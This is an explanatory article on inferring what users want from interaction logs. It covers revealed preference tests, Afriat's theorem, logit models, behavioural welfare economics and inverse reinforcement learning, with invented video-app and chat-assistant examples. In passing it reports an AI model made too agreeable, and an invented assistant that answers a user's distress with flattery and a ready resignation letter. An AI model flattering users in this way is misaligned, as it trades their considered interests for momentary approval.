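# Inferring user preferences from interaction logs: revealed preference, inverse reinforcement learning and learned embeddings

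## What interaction logs record and what it means to want something

An interaction log is a time-stamped record of what a digital system showed or said to a user and what the user did in response. Video apps, online shops, search engines and AI chat assistants keep such logs. Developers use these logs as evidence of what users want, for instance when they choose which video to show next or decide which kind of answer a model should give more often. The idea that behavior reveals preferences comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to infer consumers' preferences from their purchases. Computer scientists have since added methods for explaining whole sequences of actions and for predicting the next one.

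An interaction log records behaviour, but wanting is a state of mind, so all of these methods have to infer what users want from what they do. How large an inference this requires depends on what the log contains and on what "want" means.

### The parts of a log

Take two invented logs. The first belongs to a woman who opened a short-video app at 22:01 and is now in her third hour.

| Time | What the app showed | What she did | What happened next |
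|---|---|---|---|
| 00:47:10 | Knife sharpening, 58 seconds | Watched to the end | Next video started by itself |
| 00:48:08 | Two men quarrelling about football, 34 seconds | Watched twice, opened the comments | Next video started by itself |
| 00:49:19 | Spanish lesson, 90 seconds | Scrolled past after 2 seconds | Next video started by itself |
| 00:49:21 | Another football quarrel, 41 seconds | Watched to the end | Closed the app at 00:58, opened it again at 07:12 |

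The second belongs to a man who opened an AI assistant late in the evening.

| Time | What the assistant showed | What he did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:40 | Empty text box | Asked whether to resign before finding another job | Reply within seconds |
| 23:41 | Balanced reply of 420 words | Asked again in other words, adding that his manager is hostile | Reply within seconds |
| 23:43 | Sympathetic reply with a draft resignation letter | Gave a thumbs-up and copied the letter | 31 more messages |
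| 01:20 | Advice to sleep on it | Nothing | New conversation two days later, about a recipe |

Exposure is the set of items or responses that the system showed the user, from which the recorded choice came. Engagement is recorded activity of any kind, such as clicks, watch time, replies, session length and return visits. Explicit feedback is behaviour that the user intended as a judgement, such as the man's thumbs-up, a rating or a survey answer. Most of the other actions in the two tables can serve only as implicit feedback, which is behaviour that a developer reads as a judgement although the user didn't intend it as one. Examples include the two-second scroll past the Spanish lesson, the rephrased question and the copied letter.

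The signals an app can record depend on how its screen presents items. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRand*, released logs from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, with twelve feedback signals for each video, including click, like, "hate" and view time. One of the app's screens shows a page of thumbnails, where a click is an important sign of interest. Another plays each video as soon as the user reaches it, so there is no click to record. View time is the main signal on that screen, and a user who does nothing counts as watching.

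*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes chat logs collected by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models to people who agreed to share their transcripts. The server received separate exchanges, which the researchers joined into about a million conversations by matching the text, IP address and browser details. The average conversation had about 2.5 rounds of question and answer, but only 41 per cent had more than one. The rest stop after a single reply, and the record is the same whether the user got what he needed or gave up.

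A "user" in this log is only an approximation of a person. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), its later, larger release records each conversation's model, time, number of turns, language, content moderation results, country and hashed (scrambled) internet address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chat habits change over time, uses those addresses to stand for people. Even after its filter for shared networks, a family may count as one person, and someone who chats at home and at work may count as two. The remaining 2.5 million conversations come from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 each, and the study presents its user-level results as tentative.

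### What is missing

Neither invented log contains the options that the system never showed. The woman chose a football quarrel over a Spanish lesson, but perhaps she would have dropped both for a concert recording that the app did not offer. Logs from real feeds omit almost all the options. The full KuaiRand data hold about 322 million ordinary recommendations to 27,285 users, from a stock of 32 million videos. That is roughly 11,800 per user, so the average user's log omits more than 99.9 per cent of the stock. The videos that users were shown are not a fair sample either, because the app's own recommender picked them. Gao and colleagues therefore had the app replace some recommended videos with random ones from a pool of 7,583, about 1.2 million times over two weeks and without the users' knowledge. This gave a fairer sample of reactions, but only to videos in that pool.

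Logs also don't record why a user acted. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which builds user profiles from activity, notes that a user may skip a post because they dislike it, or because they are busy, distracted or scrolling fast. Its procedure records up to three possible explanations for a skip and draws no conclusion without support from the rest of the user's history. The threshold for a long-term preference is 20 when the evidence is explicit and 50 when it is implicit. These numbers are design choices, not measurements of how much weaker a skip is as evidence, but it is sensible to set a higher threshold for implicit evidence.

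Users' words do not make their reasons plain either. For *WildFeedback* (2024), human annotators read chat turns and marked signs of user satisfaction or dissatisfaction. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement, pairs of annotators scored 70.0 for satisfaction and 54.1 for dissatisfaction. If annotators often disagree about whether a user is dissatisfied, the predictions of a program trained on their labels are uncertain too.

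Explicit feedback removes some of this guesswork, but it can also reflect things other than the content being judged. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put one question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. When a question had come up before, the site randomly showed the visitor either a fresh answer as the model wrote it or a stored answer all at once. Among 265 texts shown both ways, the same text won 57 per cent of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29 per cent when it appeared all at once. Voters also judged the answers shown all at once to be less complete and more often incorrect. Someone who had only the texts and votes would read those votes as judgments of the wording. Implicit signals have the same weakness. In the WildChat data, Chen and colleagues found that users were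 less likely to continue a conversation when congestion had slowed the reply.

Finally, the logs don't record whether people later regret what they did. The woman opened the app again at 07:12, which is equally consistent with fondness and habit. The man may have sent the letter and been glad of it, or spent the next week trying to take it back, and his question about a recipe doesn't show which. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) treats browsing and chat logs as evidence of changing intentions, so it favours later evaluation that accounts for outcomes over a single immediate judgement.

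### Four things that "want" can mean

Even if the app's developer had all the missing information, the question "Did the woman want the second football quarrel, the one that began at 00:49:21?" could mean at least four things.

One kind of wanting is a momentary impulse, as when the clip started and she felt like watching it. The log is decent evidence of this because she stayed for all 41 seconds, though she may have been doing something else while the clip played.

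Wanting can also mean having a stable ranking of options. Perhaps she ranks football above knives and knives above Spanish every day, and ranks sleep above all three on work nights. That ranking would explain why she skipped the lesson, but it would also imply that she should have closed the app at eleven. No amount of data about videos would reveal this, because sleep was never an item in the feed.

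Or the developer may mean what the user would say on reflection, either the next day or after thinking about how she likes to spend her evenings. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) use "preferences" this way, for what people would choose "if they chose more deliberately and consciously", and they concede that nobody can measure this exactly. On reflection, the user may still endorse an impulsive choice. After a bad day, for example, she may decide that she needed three hours of mindless entertainment.

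The remaining reading is what is good for her, which need not match anything she thinks. Philosophers disagree about what that is, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) sets out the main families of answer. On a mental-state theory, the evening went well if it gave her pleasure or some other good experience. On a preference-satisfaction theory, it went well if she got what she preferred, so the answer depends on which of her preferences count. On an objective-list theory, things like health and friendship are good for her whether or not she wants them, so the lost sleep counts against the evening even if she never regrets it.

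At 23:41 the man may have wanted, on impulse, to hear that he was right, and the sympathetic reply gave him that. In general, though, he may prefer candid advisers to flattering ones. On reflection, he might be grateful for the letter or appalled by it. Whether resigning was good for him depends on his savings and his manager, and the log records only his account of the situation.

In much of daily life, the four probably agree. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe, gets one and cooks it has most likely satisfied all of them. But the word "preference" does not show which one a writer means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that the notion varies between disciplines and that no unified treatment yet serves all of them. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, blames a long deadlock in welfare economics on the failure to separate two senses of the word, one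 closely tied to choice and the other to welfare. A developer who takes watch time as a preference, and then claims to make users better off by satisfying it, has moved from the first sense to the second without an argument. A well-meaning developer hopes to raise user benefit, which is what the user gains by their own considered judgement and which many formal models call utility.

### Three questions to ask of a log

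Revealed-preference analysis tests whether the choices fit some utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. If the woman picks football over Spanish one day and Spanish over football another, no single strict ranking accounts for both choices. If she never contradicts herself in this way, directly or through a chain of other choices, the analyst can build a ranking that fits. A revealed preference is one that the analyst infers from what a person chose when other options were available, so the analyst needs to know what those options were.

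Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of someone's actions to infer a reward function that would explain them. A reward function scores each action in each situation so that good behaviour gets a high total over time. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that gets a high total, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The inverse method is useful when an action's benefit comes only later. The man's second attempt at his question took effort and gave him nothing by itself, but it makes sense if he expected a better answer to follow. To draw that conclusion, the analyst has to assume something about how well he plans.

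The third method predicts what the user will do next. A neural network turns the user's history into an embedding, a learned list of numbers that is useful for prediction, and uses it to estimate the probability of each possible action. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a trade-press report of January 2026, the ranking system of the social network X uses a user's past engagement to estimate the probability of fifteen actions for each candidate post. These range from likes, replies and time spent on the post to "not interested", blocking and reporting. The estimates don't describe what the user wants, and some critics hold that prediction involves no inference about the mind at all. A developer makes a claim about what users want when deciding which of the fifteen actions should raise a post in the feed.

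### Behaviour against talk

People who build and study these systems disagree about how far to trust behaviour. One argument for trusting it is that users spend time they could have used for something else, whereas a stated preference, one that a person reports when asked, takes almost no effort to give. A viewer can tell a survey that she loves documentaries without ever sitting through one, and she may even believe it, but she would find it much harder to keep watching them for a year if she didn't like them. Behavioural data is also plentiful, while surveys are expensive. Even Kleinberg and colleagues, who criticise reading preferences straight from clicks, grant that people's automatic responses can be better than their deliberate ones in familiar and predictable settings.

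The critics reply that people act in ways they do not endorse, and that a system which learns from those actions will produce more of them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would have welcomed the refill. Their model splits the user into an impulsive and a deliberate part, and longer sessions mean happier users as long as the impulsive part plays no role. *The Inversion Problem* similarly describes a "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders ever larger bags of Doritos. The maker earns money only if owners are pleased with the pantry in the long run, so the failure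 comes from mistaking what owners eat for what they want, rather than from greed.

Both sides are partly right, depending largely on the signal. The argument that spending money or effort shows a preference is strong for a user who pays for a subscription or crosses town for a concert. It is weak for the woman's 41 seconds, which began without any action of hers. Clicks may be more automatic than comments or reading an article to the end, as *The Inversion Problem* suggests, though an angry comment takes effort too. Time spent on a post is the most contested case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* analyses code that Twitter published in 2023. The ranking formula apparently ignored whether a user would pause on a tweet, which the analysis counts as good news because that measure favours material people "can't help rubbernecking".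 X, as Twitter is now called, does predict time spent on a post, according to PPC Land's list of its fifteen predictions.

What people say they want can also agree with what they do. The Compass system lets people state what they want to see more of in their feed and what they want to avoid. *Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which the system's users were shown more of the content they had asked for than a comparison group was, and spent a larger share of their watch time on it. So they meant their requests, and what they watched depended in part on what the feed offered.

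Developers of chat assistants face the same choice of evidence. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company had already withdrawn an update that made the model too agreeable, and it promised to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether users liked an answer in the moment. It also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Yet OpenAI still tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that a return shows the product is useful. A return visit is also a form of engagement, as it was when the woman reopened her video app at 07:12.

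## Revealed preference tests of whether choices fit a utility function

Samuelson's method starts from what a shopper bought and what it cost. If she buys one bundle of goods when a second would have cost no more, she should not buy the second on another day when she could have afforded the first. This rule compares only two purchases at a time, so it misses cycles in which she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Economists later extended it to chains of any length. *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Sydney Afriat, 1964; published in a journal in 1967) showed that purchases containing no such cycle always fit some utility function.

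### Afriat's theorem

The data consist of observations numbered t = 1 to T. Each observation contains the quantities the person chose, xₜ, and the prices at the time, pₜ. The total cost is pₜ·xₜ, the sum of each quantity times its price.

The chosen bundle xₜ is revealed preferred to another bundle y if y would have cost no more (pₜ·y ≤ pₜ·xₜ). It is strictly revealed preferred if y would have cost less. The strict case assumes that more is better. A person who could have bought y with money left over could have bought y and something extra, and she still chose xₜ.

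The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out cycles in which x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂, x₂ to x₃, and so on up to a last bundle that is strictly revealed preferred to x₁. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, briefly explain why anyone who maximises utility satisfies GARP. In such a cycle, x₁ would have at least as much utility as the last bundle, but the last bundle would have more utility than x₁, which is a contradiction.

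Afriat's contribution was the converse, which is harder to prove. If the data satisfy GARP, then there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per observation, such that for every pair of observations s and t

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle chosen in observation t, and λₜ is the value of one more unit of spending in that observation. The product pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more bundle s would have cost than bundle t. If bundle s would have cost more, its utility can exceed that of bundle t by at most the value of the extra spending. If it would have cost less, its utility must be lower by at least the value of the saving. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) describes these inequalities as fitting the data to the first-order conditions of an optimum, which require the last unit of money spent on each good to bring the same utility.

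Once the analyst has these numbers, a utility function follows directly:

U(x) = the smallest, over all t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)

With two goods, each expression of this kind describes a flat sloping plane above the map of possible bundles. Taking the lowest plane at every point gives a surface made of flat pieces, like a roof with several slopes. This function is continuous and increasing. It is also concave, so further units of a good add no more utility than earlier ones did. If any utility function under which more is better fits the data, a concave one does too, so no finite set of purchases can show that a person's utility is not concave.

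The test also takes little compute. Krishnamurthy (2025) notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that the number of steps in a direct check of GARP grows with the cube of the number of observations, and that a standard linear program can find the numbers uₜ and λₜ.

### A log that fails the test

Interaction logs rarely contain money prices, but time can take their place. Suppose the woman with the video app switches to a version with a menu, where she picks football and concert clips for her train journeys. Every clip lasts a minute. In week 1 the app plays a one-minute advert before each concert clip, and in week 2 it plays the advert before each football clip instead.

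| Week | Minutes per football clip | Minutes per concert clip | Football clips watched | Concert clips watched | Minutes spent | Minutes the other week's clips would have taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 16 |

In week 1 the minutes per unit are (1, 2) and she chose the bundle (4, 8), which took 4 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 20 minutes. The week 2 bundle, (8, 4), would have taken 8 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 16, leaving four minutes for more football, so (4, 8) is strictly revealed preferred to (8, 4). In week 2 she spent 20 minutes on (8, 4) when (4, 8) would have taken 16, so (8, 4) is also strictly revealed preferred to (4, 8), and her choices violate GARP.

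Afriat's inequalities fail as well. They require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 4λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 4λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −4(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Each week she watched more of whatever had the adverts in front of it, which is odd but not necessarily irrational. A big concert may have made her curious about music in week 1, and a cup final may have made her curious about football in week 2. GARP tests whether a single, unchanging utility function fits all her choices, so a change of taste between the weeks looks the same as a contradiction.

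The efficiency index measures how large the contradiction is. The analyst chooses a number e between 0 and 1 and counts a bundle as passed over only if it would have required at most e times what the person actually spent. With e = 0.9, the limit is 18 minutes, and the other week's clips would have taken 16, so the contradiction remains. With e = 0.8, the limit is 16 minutes. Each bundle is still revealed preferred to the other, but neither strictly, so she could be indifferent between them. Any value above 0.8 brings the contradiction back. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is the upper limit of the values of e at which the cycles disappear, which here is 16/20 = 0.8.

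An index of 0.8 means that some utility function ranks each chosen bundle at least as high as everything that would have taken up to 80 per cent of the time she spent. She may have missed better bundles that would have taken between 16 and 20 minutes, so one can read the index as allowing her to waste up to a fifth of her time. Dziewulski and colleagues mention another reading, in which people have trouble telling similar options apart. The index does not measure the share of her choices that were rational, because even if she had used the app consistently for a hundred other weeks, these two weeks would still keep the index for the whole log at 0.8 or below.

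### What a log that passes leaves open

Now suppose that she had watched 8 football clips and 6 concert clips in week 1, and 6 and 8 in week 2. Both bundles again take 20 minutes, but each would have taken 22 minutes in the other week. She never passed over one for the other, so GARP holds. With u₁ = u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, Afriat's formula gives

U(football, concerts) = the smaller of (football + 2 × concerts − 20) and (2 × football + concerts − 20)

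This function gives both of her bundles a utility of 0 and gives no higher number to anything she could have watched in the same 20 minutes, so her choices in both weeks fit it.

The recovered utility values only rank the options. Doubling them all, or applying any other transformation that keeps them in the same order, leaves the predicted choices unchanged. An analyst therefore can't conclude from them that a user enjoys one evening twice as much as another, or that she enjoys football more than some other user does.

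The log leaves even the ordering mostly undetermined. The function above ranks ten football clips equal to ten concert clips. If the analyst sets λ₁ = 2 and changes nothing else, the new function fits the log just as well but ranks the concerts higher. Setting λ₂ = 2 instead ranks the football higher. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that, in general, many different utility functions can fit the same finite data. Krishnamurthy concludes that a single utility estimate isn't useful on its own and that the analyst should work with the whole set of functions that fit. He also lists ways to pick one representative from the middle of the set, but where the data don't determine the answer, the result depends on which method the analyst chooses.

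The set can still give useful predictions. Krishnamurthy's rule predicts every choice that would keep the extended data consistent with GARP. Suppose the app drops all adverts in week 3 and the woman has 14 minutes. The prediction without her history would be anything from 0 to 14 football clips, with concerts in the remaining time. The rule uses her first two weeks, which passed the test, to narrow this to between 6 and 8. Watching 9 football clips and 5 concert clips, for example, would violate GARP. She chose 8 and 6 in week 1, when the 9 and 5 would have taken only 19 of her 20 minutes. She would now be choosing the 9 and 5 when the 8 and 6 also take 14 minutes. The prediction assumes that her tastes have not changed.

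### When passing means little

A test that almost nobody can fail gives little evidence about those who pass. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) study this problem in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*. The earliest remedy they describe, proposed by Bronars in the 1980s, is to estimate how often a person who chose at random would fail.

Suppose a user in the two weeks above picks at random, with every way of spending her 20 minutes equally likely and the number of clips treated as continuous. Her week 1 bundle would have taken less than 20 minutes in week 2 only if she watched fewer than 6⅔ of a possible 20 football clips, which has a probability of one third. The same holds for concert clips in week 2. She breaks GARP only if both happen, which has a probability of one ninth. A random user would therefore pass about 89 per cent of the time, so a pass by the woman on the train is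 very weak evidence that she has stable preferences.

More weeks with different costs would make the test harder, provided that the budgets cross. Two budgets cross when each allows some bundles that the other does not. If one budget contains the whole of another, a person who uses up each budget can choose any bundles without contradicting herself. Andreoni and colleagues cite a warning by Blundell, Browning and Crawford that tests on annual household spending can be weak for this reason, since incomes grow over time while relative prices stay fairly stable. The problem is worse in interaction logs. If a football clip and a concert clip always take one minute each, a user can watch only football one week and only concerts the next, and her choices will still satisfy GARP because she could be indifferent between the two.

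A test's ability to detect violations also depends on where people choose on each budget. Andreoni and colleagues compare an experiment on sharing money with one on gambles. The gambling experiment had more budgets and produced more violations. But choices in the sharing experiment clustered near the points where the budgets crossed, where a small deviation is enough to cause a contradiction, so in this respect its design was more efficient. A benchmark that spreads random choices evenly over each budget does not account for this clustering.

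Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reverse the burden of proof by taking random behaviour as the null hypothesis. They conclude that a consumer approximately maximises utility only if the data reject that hypothesis. This suits log analysis better than the usual practice, because a short or uninformative log then leads to no conclusion instead of one in favour of utility maximisation.

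Demanding tests have given mixed results. In Sippel's experiment, which Andreoni and colleagues summarise, people chose among eight goods under ten budgets, and 57 per cent of them violated GARP, though very few violations were severe by Afriat's index. Mattei gave people twenty budgets over eight goods and found that fewer than 4 per cent violated GARP once he allowed an efficiency of 0.95. The woman's 0.8 clearly fails that standard. Supermarket scanner data resemble interaction logs more than laboratory choices do. Echenique, Lee and Shum found frequent inconsistencies in such data, but these cost shoppers little.

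Choices can also be consistent without showing good judgement. Cox studied psychiatric hospital patients who could spend tokens at a hospital shop, and found that almost all of them chose consistently with the axioms. Burghart, Glimcher and Lazzaro found that even very drunk people remained fairly consistent. A drunk person may follow a stable ranking that they reject once sober.

### Prices, budgets and menus in real logs

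The train example was designed to suit the test. Adverts work fairly well as prices because few people watch them for pleasure. Video length is less suitable. Someone who chooses a two-hour film over a ten-minute clip gives up more time, but she may want the film partly because it fills the evening. An analyst who treats length as a price counts all her viewing time as a sacrifice, and may infer badly wrong preferences.

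The budget is also uncertain. The test treats the 20 minutes in the log as all the time she was willing to spend, but she could have kept watching after she got off the train. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a model by Deb, Kitamura, Quah and Stoye for people without a fixed budget, in which spending more lowers utility directly. It compares prices instead of bundles. A person is better off under one set of prices than another if the bundle she chose under the second would have cost less under the first, and these comparisons must not form a cycle either. The woman's original log fails this test too. Her week 1 clips would have taken 16 minutes at week 2's prices, and her week 2 clips would have taken 16 at week 1's, so each week's prices look better than the other's. The model does not require a known budget, but prices must still vary.

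Krishnamurthy presents Forges and Minelli's version of Afriat's theorem, which allows budgets with more complicated shapes, for example when a user has limits on both time and mobile data. But the analyst has to know those shapes, and a developer seldom knows how much free time a user had.

For a page of thumbnails, the analyst can ignore prices and treat the thumbnails shown as a menu. But any set of choices from menus fits a user who is indifferent between everything, so a real test needs an added assumption about what people prefer, as "more is better" did for bundles. The analyst could assume, for instance, that users prefer the same video without an advert, but no similar rule ranks videos about football against videos about Spanish. The test also requires a record of the other thumbnails on the page.

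Clips also come in whole numbers. Dziewulski and colleagues note that a person who maximises utility can still violate GARP when all goods come in whole units, because she may be unable to spend a small leftover amount on anything. Polisson and Quah showed that this doesn't happen if she can also spend on at least one divisible good, even one the analyst doesn't observe. Free time outside the app could plausibly be such a good.

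### The logit model for click data

Users often contradict their earlier choices, for example when they tap the wrong thumbnail or want something different than they did before. Developers and economists therefore often analyze click data with a random-utility model, which predicts how likely each choice is. Daniel McFadden set out the standard version in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1974).

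In this model the utility of option i on a given occasion is Vᵢ + εᵢ. Vᵢ is the stable part, which the analyst estimates, often from features such as topic and length. εᵢ is a random part that covers moods, slips and everything else that the analyst can't see. The user chooses the option with the highest total. If the random parts are independent of one another and all follow the same Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, then the probability of choosing option i from the displayed set S is

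P(i from S) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ), where the sum runs over every option j in S

If a page shows only a football clip with V = 1 and a Spanish lesson with V = 0, the user picks football with probability 2.72/3.72, or about 73 per cent. To fit the model, the analyst searches for the values of V that make the recorded clicks most probable.

Only differences between the Vs matter, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Unlike the numbers in Afriat's construction, the sizes of these differences are meaningful, but only relative to the amount of randomness in the user's choices. A small difference between football and Spanish may mean that the user hardly cares which one she gets, or that she cares a lot but taps carelessly.

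The assumption that the random parts are independent implies that the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is on the page. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a football clip and a Spanish video have equal scores, so each gets half the clicks, and the app adds a second, almost identical football clip. The logit model predicts one third for each video, which raises football's share from a half to two thirds. A user who first decides between football and Spanish would more likely still give Spanish half her clicks and each football clip a quarter. The model fails because whatever makes her want one football clip today also makes her want the other, so their random parts are not independent. This is a practical problem for recommenders, because their pages are full of near-duplicates. Economists have developed models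 that let related options share part of their randomness, and have used a richer choice model to study viewing on Netflix.

The logit formula also depends on the choice set S. If an analyst includes videos that the user never saw, the fitted model treats them as rejected and scores them too low. The logit model doesn't require the perfect consistency that GARP does, but like any menu-based test, it requires data on which videos the user saw.

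### Choices depend on beliefs

A user may click on a thumbnail showing last night's winning goal and get a video of two men arguing about the referee. Her click is evidence that she wanted to see the goal, but an analyst who knows only which video she opened will record a preference for the argument.

Philosophers and economists have raised a general objection to revealed preference: choices depend on both what people want and what they believe about their options. The same choice can therefore come from different combinations of the two. Daniel Hausman argues in *Revealed Preference, Belief, and Game Theory* (2000) that this is why choices can't define preferences on their own. An economist can infer a preference from a choice by assuming what the person believed, but the inference then rests on that assumption as well as the choice. Hausman adds that game theory needs preferences over outcomes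 that a player never gets to choose between, because the outcomes also depend on what other players do.

Amartya Sen showed that menus can change beliefs. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he imagines someone who accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance when the alternative is to go home. If the acquaintance offers tea or cocaine, the same person may go home. Adding cocaine to the menu then reverses his choice between tea and home, which violates the usual consistency conditions, including logit's independence of irrelevant alternatives. His behaviour is still sensible, because he learns something about his host from the offer. An app user may likewise open a health video on a page of university lectures but avoid it on a page of miracle cures.

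Beliefs matter even more in feeds that play one video at a time. When a user scrolls past a Spanish lesson, she compares it with whatever she expects to come next, and the log does not record that expectation. She may like Spanish lessons but have expected the next clip to be better.

An analyst can reduce the problem by looking at behaviour after the user has learned more. If the woman closes the misleading video after three seconds, the short view partly offsets the click as evidence of her interest. Bayesian versions of revealed preference also model what people learn before they act, and researchers have applied one to YouTube. All of these methods still need assumptions about beliefs, so they make the problem manageable but don't refute Hausman's point.

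### Welfare when choices conflict

A related problem in behavioural economics is how to judge a person's welfare when their choices conflict. According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008), most proposals equate welfare with well-being, which then has to be measured. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, instead keep choice as the standard. In their view, choices deserve respect "because they are choices", whether or not they reflect some deeper aim. The analyst therefore doesn't need a utility function that explains the person's behaviour or a theory of what the person was thinking.

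Bernheim and Rangel's main tool is a relation written P\*. Roughly, x P\* y holds if the person never chooses y when x is available. If a user has often seen football clips and knife-sharpening clips on the same page and has never picked the knives, then football P\* knives, and the analyst can recommend football with some confidence. If she sometimes picks football and sometimes knives, P\* ranks neither above the other. Under weak assumptions P\* never forms a cycle, and they show that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a person's choices.

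To apply this, Bernheim and Rangel separate the options from ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but that a planner would not count as part of the option, such as the time of the choice, the order of presentation or the default. Suppose the woman tells the app at eight in the evening to lock at eleven, then overrides the lock at eleven. She chose sleep over videos at eight and reversed that choice at eleven. If the time of choice is an ancillary condition, P\* doesn't rank either option above the other. Discussing a conflict with this structure, Bernheim and Rangel note that some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation had not yet distorted it, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. They conclude that choice data alone can't settle the matter.

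The analyst may also exclude some choices, such as those caused by a confusing or manipulative situation. Bernheim and Rangel allow this but want a justification for each exclusion. A click on the misleading football thumbnail is an obvious candidate, but to justify excluding it, the developer has to show that the thumbnail misled the user, which requires evidence about her beliefs. So the framework relies less on assumptions about a person's aims than on assumptions about what she knew.

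Another weakness of P\* for interaction logs is that one accidental tap on a knife video is enough to remove the ranking. Bernheim and Rangel offer a partial answer: an analyst can safely ignore minor anomalies as an approximation. But the developer must then decide which taps are anomalies. And in a feed that plays one clip after another, a user rarely has two clips available at the same time, so the logs contain little data for inferring P\*.

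In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, which explain what a person did, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They list five circumstances in which the two are more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. Retirement saving is an example of passive choice. Many more workers take part in a savings plan when their employer enrols them automatically than when they have to sign up, although they are free to choose either way. Workers who do nothing save under one rule and not under the other, so their inaction can't show whether they prefer to save.

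Most of these circumstances were present during the woman's third hour on the video app. The next clip started by itself, she had never seen it, and she would not feel the ill effects of watching until the next morning. A user who searches for a recipe he has cooked many times faces hardly any of these circumstances, so his choice is much better evidence of what is good for him.

Beshears and colleagues also suggest ways to learn more about normative preferences. One is to require an active decision, which an app could do by stopping after each clip until the user picks another. Doing nothing would then be a choice to stop, but the interruptions would annoy people who were happy to let the clips run. Another is to give more weight to the choices people make after long experience. This works well for someone who has tried forty recipes and returned to three, but is less convincing for a feed,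 where after a year a person may have learned what she likes or simply formed a habit. They also recommend asking people what they prefer and treating the answers as evidence alongside their choices.

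## Inverse reinforcement learning from sequences of user actions

Suppose the woman on the train opens a concert clip and the app plays two adverts first. At each advert she can continue or close the app, and she always continues. An analyst who looked at each choice on its own would conclude that she prefers watching adverts to closing the app, when she only sits through them to reach the concert. Inverse reinforcement learning can avoid this mistake because it models what each action leads to.

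### A session as a Markov decision process

The method describes a session as a Markov decision process. Its states are the situations the user can be in, here the four screens in the table. Its actions are what she can do in each state, and its transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. A reward function scores the states. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much as the same reward now. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the rewards of the first advert, the second advert and the concert clip. The closed app has reward 0.

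| Screen | If she continues | If she closes | Discounted total if she always continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First advert | Second advert | App closed | r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ |
| Second advert | Concert clip | App closed | r₂ + γr₃ |
| Concert clip | App closed | App closed | r₃ |
| App closed | App closed | App closed | 0 |

Every transition in this example is certain. In a feed, the recommender picks the next clip, and a developer can estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often each screen followed another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. But recommenders choose clips partly based on the user's history, so the state has to include that history or a good summary of it, and the number of states soon becomes very large.

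*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) separates the environment, which it takes as known, from the person's preferences, which it infers. The standard model also assumes that the person knows how the environment works. Since a feed's log doesn't record what a user expects to see next, the model assumes that she expects each kind of clip as often as the app shows it. If her expectations are wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong.

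### The inequalities a reward must satisfy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal and asked which reward functions would make it so. In their simplest case, rewards depend only on the state. All actions in a state then bring the same immediate reward, so the best action is the one that leads to the best future. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an explanatory article from 2018, gives their condition in matrix form:

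(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

R is the list of rewards, P₁ is the table of transition probabilities under the observed actions, Pₐ is the same table for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R equals the discounted totals in the last column above. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the observed action leads to a future at least as good as the one action a leads to.

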